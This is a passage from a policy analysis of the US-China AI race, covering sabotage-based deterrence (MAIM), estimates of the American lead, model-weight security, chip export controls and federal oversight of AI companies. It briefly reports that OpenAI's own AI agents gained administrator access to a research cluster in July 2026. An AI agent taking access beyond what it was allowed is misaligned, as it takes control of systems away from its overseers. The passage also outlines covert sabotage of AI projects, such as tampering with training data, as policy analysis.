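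Kreps's case for speed depends on rivals being able to observe benchmark results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. That condition looked doubtful in 2026, when Anthropic's fastest gains came from unreleased models and it redacted much of METR's evidence about them. Competition gives companies and governments more reasons for secrecy, so a faster race may well be harder to observe. Transparency would help whether the race is fast or slow, and Brundage wants more of it too. Together, the two chapters support making progress easier to observe rather than faster.

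### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller sorts the options by how they would change an attacker's calculation. The first is denial, which makes an attack unlikely to succeed. It includes active defenses, concealment, stronger buildings and software, and enough redundancy that no single loss is crippling. The main drawback is that a country pays for most of this in advance, whether or not anyone attacks. Partial protection may also achieve little, because the attacker can target the remaining weak points.

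Denial works badly against attacks that cost the attacker little. Suppose a covert cyberattack has a cost of 1 and a 5% chance of success. With q at 0.5 and L at 100, its expected benefit is 2.5, which exceeds its cost, so the attack looks worthwhile. A missile strike with a cost of 10 would need at least a 20% chance of success. Sabotage is therefore a more likely form of preventive attack than bombing.

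Mueller includes attacks on the rival's offensive forces in the same category, since destroying a weapon also prevents its use. These attacks are far more dangerous, because to the rival they look exactly like the aggression it feared.

The second option is punishment, which means threatening retaliation that would hurt the attacker more than the attack could help it. The United States already pays for the forces it would need, so punishment may be cheaper than protecting every vulnerable point. The threat is credible against a bombing campaign, but few people would believe a threat of nuclear retaliation for a corrupted training run. Retaliation in kind, against the attacker's own AI projects, may not deter a state that is losing the race, because that state may gladly give up its projects to destroy the leader's.

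Punishing an attacker also requires knowing who it is. If an attacker loses 1 unit by carrying out an attack and would lose another 20 to retaliation, its total expected loss is 3 when the chance of being identified is 10% and 17 when the chance is 80%. Better attribution therefore deters attacks without threatening anyone who doesn't make them. The slow tracing of the Hugging Face attack shows that attribution still needs much improvement.

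The third option is reassurance, which makes peace look more attractive. The United States might be open about its projects, or companies in the two countries might do joint research. A government could also deliberately leave its AI infrastructure vulnerable, so that rivals can punish it if it misbehaves. Promises of good conduct can be hard to believe too, because leaders change and agreements lapse. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue for as long as both sides behave.

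These approaches partly conflict. A country can't fully protect its data centers and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival, and sharing technology may improve the rival's ability to attack. Choosing where to build data centers also involves a tradeoff. Mueller mentions that placing likely targets near civilians would make retaliation more credible, which would raise C. Hendrycks and colleagues want large data centers far from cities so that an attack kills fewer people, though this would lower C. The remote site seems better, since the most likely attacks are covert and would kill few people wherever the data center was.

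### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the threat of attack can keep the peace. They call their doctrine Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state that sought dominance through AI would have its rivals at its mercy if it succeeded, and would endanger everyone if it lost control of the system. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and the state, knowing this, would not start it.

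The doctrine includes a ladder of possible responses. The lowest rung is espionage against the developers. Covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often, comes next, followed by open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supplies. Physical strikes are the next rung, though Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary. The highest rung is a wider conflict in which states threaten targets unrelated to AI.

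*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage already deters states from racing to superintelligence, so they don't have to negotiate such an arrangement. It also argues that sabotage is easier than defense. An underground data center might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and be very hard to cool or expand. Hackers and insiders could still get in, and a rival could interfere during construction. The hoped-for result is a stalemate that delays superintelligence and leaves ordinary AI services alone.

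The doctrine works only if a rival can recognize a bid for dominance. IAPS's view of Chinese espionage supports the doctrine here, but detecting a project is easier than knowing its purpose. Suppose a country has 20 large AI projects, one of which is a bid for dominance, and an intelligence agency has an 80% chance of flagging that one and a 10% chance of flagging each of the others. On average it flags 0.8 dangerous projects and 1.9 harmless ones, so about 70% of the projects it flags are harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is complying. Inspections would help a good deal, but they would require a negotiated agreement, and Hendrycks and colleagues present the doctrine partly as a way to avoid lengthy negotiations.

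The next difficulty is deciding where to draw the line for sabotage. A state can expect sabotage if any rival considers its project an unacceptable risk, so in practice the most nervous rival sets the threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about fully autonomous AI research, rather than research in which AI assists people. This is a sensible place for a line, but laboratories may cross it gradually, and outsiders would have trouble telling when. Another problem, described by Mueller, is that an opponent can safely go right up to a precise red line. A vague one may keep the opponent further away, but it leads to more surprises.

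The risk of escalation is harder to answer. The doctrine depends on everyone knowing that states are ready to sabotage each other, but covert sabotage works best if nobody knows it has happened. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often fail unpredictably, which helps hide sabotage. But a government that knows this may also blame a rival for an ordinary failure. Sabotage may also have to be repeated, because the victim will try again. If each act has a 30% chance of leading to an open cyberattack in return, and each of those has a 30% chance of leading to a physical strike, one act leads to a strike 9% of the time. Ten acts would lead to at least one strike about 61% of the time, if the chances are independent. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree in advance on what each level of escalation means. That could prevent some misreadings, though a leader who has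 just lost the country's most valuable computers may not care how the attack was classified.

Spreading computing across several sites weakens the threat of sabotage. Suppose an attack has a 70% chance of disabling any one site. If a project has five sites and any of them could carry on alone, the attacker has to disable all five, and the chance of success falls to 17%. A flaw in software that all the sites share could bring it back up to 70%. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore put more weight on hackers and insiders than on missiles. Even so, sabotage can't erase what researchers have learned, and copies of a model's weights may survive elsewhere. IAPS raises the possibility that Chinese scientists with fewer chips will turn to methods that need less computing. A project using those methods would be harder for American intelligence to find.

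Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states can still threaten targets outside AI if sabotage might fail. The doctrine then becomes ordinary coercion between nuclear powers, with the usual credibility problems.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends MAIM more broadly, arguing that building superintelligence would create enormous tension with or without it, and that the right stabilizing measures could turn an existing impulse toward sabotage into deterrence. The first claim is persuasive, because states can already sabotage each other's projects and it would be foolish to ignore that. The second has less support, because deterrence requires a fairly clear offense and a response that its target can connect to that offense.

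*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a suggestion by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers might coexist if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. This is close to the reverse of MAIM, since the threat protects the infrastructure instead of putting it at risk. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing the threat of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

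As long as American companies lead, if the United States accepts MAIM, it accepts that China can veto their most ambitious projects. People who think those projects are likely to escape control might welcome the veto, but those who trust the companies and distrust Beijing will want to remove it.

### Riding out the race

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy that borrows from the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The United States would make its AI sector resilient enough that an attack would achieve little, and would develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whichever way the race goes and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

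In the formula, resilience lowers e, and the countermeasures lower q for the United States by making domination by a rival less likely. If the United States believes it can survive a Chinese breakthrough, it has less reason to attack China. The strategy therefore restrains both sides even if only one adopts it. It also has the advantage over MAIM of needing no agreement on which projects are dangerous.

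The cost of resilience is harder to judge. Suppose companies spend $500 billion a year on AI infrastructure and there is a 2% chance each year of an attack that would do $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $20 billion a year. If resilience halves both the chance of an attack and the damage, the expected loss falls to $5 billion, so resilience is worth paying up to $15 billion a year for, or 3% of the spending. If the chance of an attack is only 0.2%, it is worth up to $1.5 billion a year. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the government should start with backups, staff vetting and better detection of intrusions, and wait to build underground data centers until the threat looks much greater. Some of this spending would also be useful in peacetime. RAND argues in a separate paper that the ability to manage AI accidents and misuse may become a competitive advantage.

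Companies own most of what needs protecting, and they will resist measures that slow them down unless they are convinced of the danger. The people most likely to be convinced may also be the least willing to accept a slowdown. As Mueller notes in his earlier chapter, the more valuable it seems to reach AGI first, the more serious any delay will seem.

The strategy also makes the large assumption that a country can withstand a rival's success. If the first state to build AGI gained an overwhelming and permanent advantage, the losing side would benefit little from having intact data centers. Frelinger and Mueller describe the expectation of such an advantage as a cause of the dangerous race. The evidence on decisive weapons supports their skepticism about such an advantage over the United States, because its nuclear forces are large and varied. The evidence is less reassuring about a quick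 conventional defeat near Taiwan, so the countermeasures matter as much as the data centers.

Resilience might alarm Beijing as well. Hendrycks and colleagues compare fortified AI projects to the missile defenses that the superpowers limited by treaty in 1972, and warn that even rumors of fortification could frighten a rival. Mueller replies in effect that most protective measures add little offensive power. Both points have some force, but for different measures. Backup power for hospitals and cloud services threatens nobody, whereas one secret, heavily defended project with most of the country's best chips would look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Rideout is safest if the government spreads protection across the whole sector and lets China see this.

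Resilience makes an attack less useful, but the rival would still fear what an American AGI might do, and a desperate government may act on poor odds. However, in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds accumulating dangers such as misuse and misalignment to a game-theoretic model of the race and finds that they can create conditions for cooperation. A government that believes both sides could lose has a reason to talk even if it doesn't trust its rival. Mueller would like that dialogue to begin with areas of common interest. In the meantime, he advises the leader of the race not to oversell what AGI will do for its armed forces. Washington could easily follow this advice, but companies looking for investors have a strong incentive to ignore it.

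## Measuring and protecting the American lead

The size of the American lead affects whether the United States can safely slow down and how desperate China's leaders might become. Estimates from 2026 range from almost nothing to eight months. Some of that spread reflects real differences between tasks, but much of it comes from how people measure the lead.

### Months, points and percentages

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and uses it to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

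The estimated lag depends heavily on how "clearly" is defined. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled data and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This standard is generous to the open model, and the lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher score outright. The lag can also be estimated from the average gap, which was 8 points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since late 2024, so the gap equals about seven months of progress (8 ÷ 14 × 12).

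Even seven months may be too low an estimate. Open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. Closed laboratories also sometimes keep their best models unreleased.

Epoch AI has measured the gap between American and Chinese models separately from the gap between closed and open models. People often treat the two as the same because the leading open-weight models of 2026 were mostly Chinese. From 2023 through December 2025, when Epoch's data end, every model at the frontier of its index was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a low of four and a high of 14.

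The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), gives the smallest estimate of the American lead. The estimate uses scores from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In March, the top American model scored 1,503 and the top Chinese model 1,464, a lead of 2.7%. Stanford HAI concludes that the gap has "effectively closed".

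The percentage means very little, because Arena's scale, like the chess ratings it imitates, has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would change no prediction about which model beats which, but would cut the lead to 1.6%. By the chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. That is a small edge in ordinary conversation, and most of a defense department's concerns are about other uses. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a high Arena rank may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

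Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between American and Chinese models on leading benchmarks at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. Percentages like this shrink as tests get too easy. If one model scored 95 out of 100 and another 89, the gap would be about 6%, but the second model would have made more than twice as many mistakes.

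### One model, several lags

The measured American lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, depends on the task. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. On short cyber tasks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found it comparable to a closed model released five months earlier. But on "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network, it did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and had not been at the frontier.

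The other Chinese model AISI tested, GLM-5.2, was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the network. AISI therefore put the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such ranges, and it warns that the narrowing does not predict whether open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April.

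In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. K3 finished the 32-step test "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, about three months after AISI reported the first success by any model. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a second test, built on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41. China was about three months behind as measured by first success, but nobody can yet estimate its lag in reliability on the hardest steps, because K3 scored zero on them.

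By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, using its own index and the newer GLM-5.3. An assessor who needs one figure could reasonably use seven months for demanding work, but should expect that figure to change.

### Chips, money and use

The American lead looks much larger in the inputs to AI. Stanford HAI counts $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion in Chinese ones, a ratio of 23. Private investment understates what China spends, because state-backed "guidance funds" put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That averages almost $8 billion a year, and adding it to the Chinese figure would cut the ratio to about 14, though this is only a rough guide because the spending was certainly uneven. The American government's AI contracts and grants came to only $20.4 billion over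 2013–2024, according to Stanford HAI. The private investment figures cover funding rounds, so they also miss what large companies in both countries spend out of their own profits.

Stanford HAI estimates the world's AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidia's products supply over 60% of that capacity, and Huawei's supply a small but growing share. The American lead is in chip design, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so a war over Taiwan could take away much of that lead. Stanford HAI also counts 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. This is weaker evidence of a lead than it looks, because the count treats a small server hall the same as a giant campus.

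The United States does not lead in AI use. About 28% of its people use generative AI, which ranks it 24th, well behind Singapore at 61%. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Neither figure measures how well an army or an intelligence agency uses AI, but if adoption determines which countries gain power, both deserve as much attention as the benchmark scores.

### Models nobody outside has seen

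All the comparisons use models that have been released, or at least that outsiders could test. The risk of a surprise depends on the gap between the best models each side has in private. That gap equals the public gap, plus the time American companies hold models back before release, minus the time Chinese companies do.

Suppose the public gap is seven months and American companies hold their best models back for four months (all the holding times here are invented). If Chinese companies hold theirs back for one month, the private gap is ten months. If they hold theirs back for six months, the private gap is five months. They would have to hold models back for eleven months to erase the lead.

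There is little public evidence about how long Chinese developers wait before releasing their models. Chinese companies have had commercial reasons to release quickly and fewer spare chips on which to run a secret model. Both suggest a short delay. But a state project would not need customers and might not publish anything. Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese unreleased models should therefore have a wider range, in both directions, than estimates for released models, and narrowing that range is a job for intelligence agencies.

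### What a factor of 3.4 buys

A lag in months becomes a difference in capability once someone assumes a rate of progress. The newsletter writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, says that the length of software task AI can complete doubles about every four months. If the lag is L and the doubling time is D, the leader's tasks are 2^(L/D) times as long:

- A four-month lag gives a factor of 2.
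- A seven-month lag gives about 3.4 (2^1.75).
- With METR's faster doubling time of 89 days, a four-month lag gives about 2.6 and a seven-month lag more than 5.

A 3.4-fold lead in time horizon matters mainly for jobs of intermediate length. If the follower's models have a time horizon of 5 hours and the leader's have one of 17, both sides can automate most jobs that take a person an hour, and neither can rely on AI for a job that takes a month. Treating the lead as a military advantage of 3.4 to one would require evidence that the jobs in between decide wars.

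The follower can also make up for lower skill by trying more often. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten, as Kimi K3 did, has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, provided the attempts are independent and nobody reacts to the failures. Extra attempts may be cheap. AISI estimates that a full-length run on its simulated network costs about $85 with the American models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one American run, but more runs won't help if the model can't do one of the steps at all.

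Models behind the frontier can also do serious damage. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet been delivered to users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A lag of seven months is also short compared with the years a military takes to adopt new technology. The most dependable benefit of the lead is the one AISI describes, time for defenders to prepare with the best models before everyone else has similar ones.

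### How a lead gets away

A rival that steals a model's weights gets the finished model, but not the knowledge of how to build the next one. The basic defense is to keep few copies on few machines and to limit how fast data can leave them. If the weights fill one terabyte (an illustrative size) and outgoing data is limited to one megabyte per second, the theft takes more than 11 days, which gives security staff a chance to notice. The limit must be high enough for the company to serve its customers, and it doesn't prevent a thief from carrying out a disk.

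Insiders are harder to stop because their access is legitimate. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputing systems to his personal cloud account while dealing with companies in China. Companies can require two people to approve any access to weights and can watch for unusual downloads, but neither measure stops engineers from taking their knowledge with them when they leave. Treating researchers well may therefore protect the lead as much as surveillance does. Researchers who move to the United States can also add to the lead, but Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers doing so has fallen 89% since 2017.

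Distillation is a way to copy a model through its outputs, without a break-in. The copier asks a strong model millions of questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which a busy programmer might also produce, so the pattern is visible only when someone compares accounts. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has made a similar accusation about Kimi K3, and suggests that distillation may help explain why K3 is so much weaker at attacks than at other things. American companies block the most dangerous answers, so a copier can't train on them.

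Companies can defend against distillation by verifying customers, sharing information about suspicious accounts with each other, and hiding their models' detailed reasoning. None of these defenses is complete, because customers must still receive the answers they pay for. Still, distillation can only bring a follower close to the models on sale, so it is less useful to a state that wants to get ahead.

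Publishing research makes it available to rivals. Companies have already restricted much of what they share. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, of which 80 were released without their training code. Closing this channel further would have a drawback, because American companies also learn from published Chinese research. China produced 41 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024, and DeepSeek published the training method behind its R1 model. Releasing a model's weights gives away much more than publishing a paper, yet the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk cover certain closed models and reportedly no open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

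Smugglers move chips into China through shell companies and third countries. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips had reached China this way in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. More export inspectors would help, as would chips that transmit their approximate location. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, often legally, and customs inspections won't detect this.

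### RAND's five levels

In 2024, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* listed 38 ways to attack a laboratory's weights and defined five levels of security by the attacker each should defeat.

| Level | Attacker | Rough budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | A capable professional hacker | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's ordinary operations | $10 million |
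| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operations | $1 billion |

If AGI is as valuable as the race to build it implies, a state would spend as much to steal it as RAND's fifth security level assumes. RAND thought that no laboratory could reach that level at the time, and that getting there would take years and the government's help.

Security has improved since then but still falls well short of what is needed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stronger protections, including limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to model weights. Anthropic designed these to stop criminals and similar groups, and explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and states that target the company with novel attacks. Google DeepMind now states its security goals in terms of RAND's levels. The federal government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the Defense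 Department, the intelligence agencies and CAISI to help write standards for high-security data centers. There is little public evidence that any laboratory has reached RAND's fourth level, and IAPS's judgment that American security probably couldn't keep China out still looks right.

RAND also assumed in its scheme that the attackers would be people. But in July 2026, OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. A laboratory that lets AI agents run its experiments in effect has thousands of new insiders, and it needs to limit what each of them can access.

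### Chip controls

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a license to sell chips above certain performance limits to China. The rules also cover the machines that make advanced chips and many chips made abroad with American technology. The limits have changed several times, partly because Nvidia designed slower chips, such as the H20, to stay under them.

The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing performance. In January 2026, the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to export chips of this class to China and began reviewing applications case by case. A seller has to show that American customers will still have enough supply, keep shipments to China below half of its American sales, and have the chips tested in the United States. The government collects 25% of the chips' value. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained banned from sale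 to China. To protect Chinese chipmakers, Beijing then discouraged its own companies from buying the H200.

The argument that export controls buy time depends on the chip shortage they cause. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his problem was the chip embargo, not money. A shortage limits both how large a model a country can train and how many copies it can run, and the number of copies may matter more for a military.

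The effect of the chip controls on model quality is less impressive. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release. The compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and Moonshot could draw on what the field had learned in the meantime, including, if Anthropic is right, from Anthropic's models. Still, a large disadvantage in chips does not produce an equally large lag in model quality. Nobody can infer the effect of the controls from the size of the gap, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them.

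The argument against export controls is that they guarantee Chinese chipmakers a market. Suppose China could buy 100 units of computing power a year if the United States sold freely. Under controls, it gets 40 units in the first year, all from domestic factories. If their output grows by 40% a year, China gets 56 units in the second year, 78 in the third and 110 in the fourth. With these invented numbers, the controls reduce China's computing power for three years but leave it with a chip supply that the United States can't cut off. They are a good policy if AGI arrives within those three years and a doubtful one if it takes fifteen. The argument is weaker if China would have built the industry anyway, and Beijing's reluctance to buy the H200 suggests that it would. In that case, selling chips would give up the delay without making China much more dependent on American suppliers.

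Controls may also raise the risk of war. They support the belief that Washington is seeking dominance, which makes a preventive attack look more worthwhile. And if China can't buy Taiwan's best chips, it loses less if a war destroys the factories. Both effects are plausible but hard to measure, and Chinese leaders also have reasons for wanting Taiwan that are much older than AI.

On balance, the controls on chipmaking machines are the easiest to defend, because they slow China's progress toward the self-reliance that controls on chips encourage. Selling China large numbers of H200s would weaken the American lead in quantity of computing, the one advantage that China can't copy through distillation or published papers. Anyone who relies on the controls should still expect them to provide only limited extra time and should have a use for it, such as spending two years reaching RAND's fourth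 security level.

### Secrecy and outside checks

Better security means fewer people see a laboratory's work, and outside testers are among the first a company might exclude. Their access carries some risk, but if a hypothetical 1,000 employees can already reach a sensitive system, admitting ten vetted testers adds only 1% to the number of people who could leak. Testers can also work on the company's premises, as METR did at Anthropic, or question a model without holding its weights.

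Companies mostly need to hide from rivals how they build a model, while the government and the public mostly need to know what the model can do, how fast that is changing and what has gone wrong. UK AISI and CAISI, for example, published K3's scores without publishing any attacks. The two kinds of information do sometimes overlap, as in the METR evidence that Anthropic redacted. A government team with security clearances could read such evidence in full and publish its conclusions, so that the public would at least not depend on the company to decide what was too sensitive to check.

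## Deciding how far government should direct the companies

A government team needs a legal right to see all of an AI company's secrets, but the federal government has almost no such right, so officials mostly see what the companies choose to show them. The government could keep relying on the companies' promises, pass laws that require audits and reports, test models in partnership with the companies, or build AGI itself in a national project. These arrangements differ in how fast they can start, how well they protect secrets, how likely they are to catch an unsafe system, who is accountable for mistakes, and whether existing law allows them.

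### Promises

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will monitor its models for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep the models from breaking into computer systems. An internal team and an outside auditor will each check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed.

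The great advantage of a promise over a law is that companies can begin all this at once. An internal team of this kind might have noticed that OpenAI had left its monitoring off before the July attack on Hugging Face. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, so six audits may each measure something different. Under the four commitments, companies also send every report to their own boards and don't have to tell the government anything.

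*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

If each of the six companies has a 95% chance of keeping its promises through a given year, and those chances are independent, the probability that all six keep them is 74% (0.95⁶). The chances probably aren't independent, because a company that sees a rival break its promises has a reason to do the same. A broken promise might still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a company that advertised outside audits and skipped them could be punished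 for misleading people, though not for running a dangerous model.

Trump also signed an executive order that day, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". It gives nobody new authority over a laboratory. The new term keeps the old legal definition, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. That definition covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, which arguably includes spam filters. Some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). An official who reads "SI" in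 a memo might not be able to tell whether the writer means a chatbot or a system far beyond human ability. The president's science adviser had until November 28 to propose a new definition for Congress, and a careless one could determine which systems a later safety law covers.

### Rules with penalties

The accord itself says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A law could bind companies that never signed, require audit results to be sent to a regulator, and set fines for anyone who hid them.

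President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make AI developers report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. California has since required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

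Whether a fine deters a company depends on the chance of getting caught. If skipping a test brings a product to market a month sooner, which is worth $200 million, and auditors catch one violation in four (all invented figures), the fine must exceed $800 million before skipping the test loses money on average. A $1 million fine would barely reduce the expected gain. The auditors' independence matters as much as the fine, since an auditing firm that depends on a laboratory for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the auditors itself.

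Binding rules take a long time to pass, and they go out of date. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched a leading model with far less compute, so a rule that applies only above a fixed amount of compute may soon miss dangerous models. A rule based on measured capabilities lasts longer but requires somebody to run good tests.

The administration may be considering a compromise. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Wall Street has one, FINRA, which writes rules for brokers and fines those who break them. Clayton knows the model well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA. But FINRA has power because federal law makes most brokers join such a body. Without a similar law, an AI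 version would be another voluntary commitment, since a company that disliked a ruling could leave.

### Testing in partnership

The federal government's main arrangement with the laboratories comes from an earlier order, Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2 and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to make them "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners. These steps are voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

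The NSA knows things that private auditors don't, such as which flaws foreign hackers are using and how American military networks are built. Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that the fiscal 2026 defense act directs the agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on preventing theft and sabotage by hostile states. In a fuller partnership, the government would offer companies guarded data centers and staff vetting in return for access to their models. This is probably the only way to reach RAND's highest security levels without nationalizing the companies.

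The access period in an earlier draft was 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The industry preferred a month, but even 90 days would have delayed sales more than research, because a company can keep improving a model while the government tests it. The order's largest gap is that it does not cover models a company keeps for its own use, such as those behind Anthropic's speed-up in 2026. It also does not cover a model that is very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking.

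Accountability is also weak because the administration had kept the framework for these reviews confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president to publish it. There is a good case for classifying the tests themselves, but it is hard to see why the rules about who gets early access should be secret, since early access is commercially valuable and officials could use it to reward friends. Eastern Mirror's *Donald Trump signs AI order to boost cyber defence* quotes Senator Mark Warner's separate complaint that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also finds that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order.

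### The quarrel with Anthropic

A partnership also requires both sides to want it. In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department labeled the company a risk and barred itself and its contractors from using Anthropic's products, as tportal's *Pao dogovor Pentagona i kompanija* recounts. It then agreed with seven other companies to use their AI on classified networks. Google's contract reportedly allows use for "any lawful government purpose". Okaz's *البنتاغون يعزز ترسانته الرقمية بشراكات سرية* lists planning operations and targeting weapons among the uses.

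The department's best argument is that elected officials and the commanders under them should decide how the country fights, and that a vendor shouldn't be able to veto their decisions. Anthropic's best argument is that a developer knows where its model is unreliable, and that "lawful" is a poor limit where the law hasn't caught up with what AI can do.

Each side has a point. A law passed by Congress could settle the dispute better than a contract can, because it would set the same limits for every supplier. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that drafts of the fiscal 2027 defense act include provisions on autonomous weapons and AI procurement.

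The quarrel also affects safety testing, because a laboratory that has seen the government punish a company over one disagreement may voluntarily tell the government less about its next model.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, the leading recommendation to Congress from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission was a "Manhattan Project-like" program to acquire AGI. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and to give AI the military's highest priority rating, so that suppliers would have to fill orders for AI first. Under this plan, private companies would still do much of the work.

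In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, addressed a memo to the president titled *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*. The memo proposes several programs in parallel, arguing that AGI is "not a pure hardware game" and that the country can afford more than one attempt. One program would be a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, under a general, where the government could use AGI directly and build quickly. A six-month steering committee, modeled on the body that launched American work on radar and the atomic bomb in 1940, would report to the president. The memo also calls for the National Security Council to prepare options for destroying or delaying hostile AGI systems. It argues that China is better organized because it already has two national institutes devoted to AGI, while the United States has no such program.

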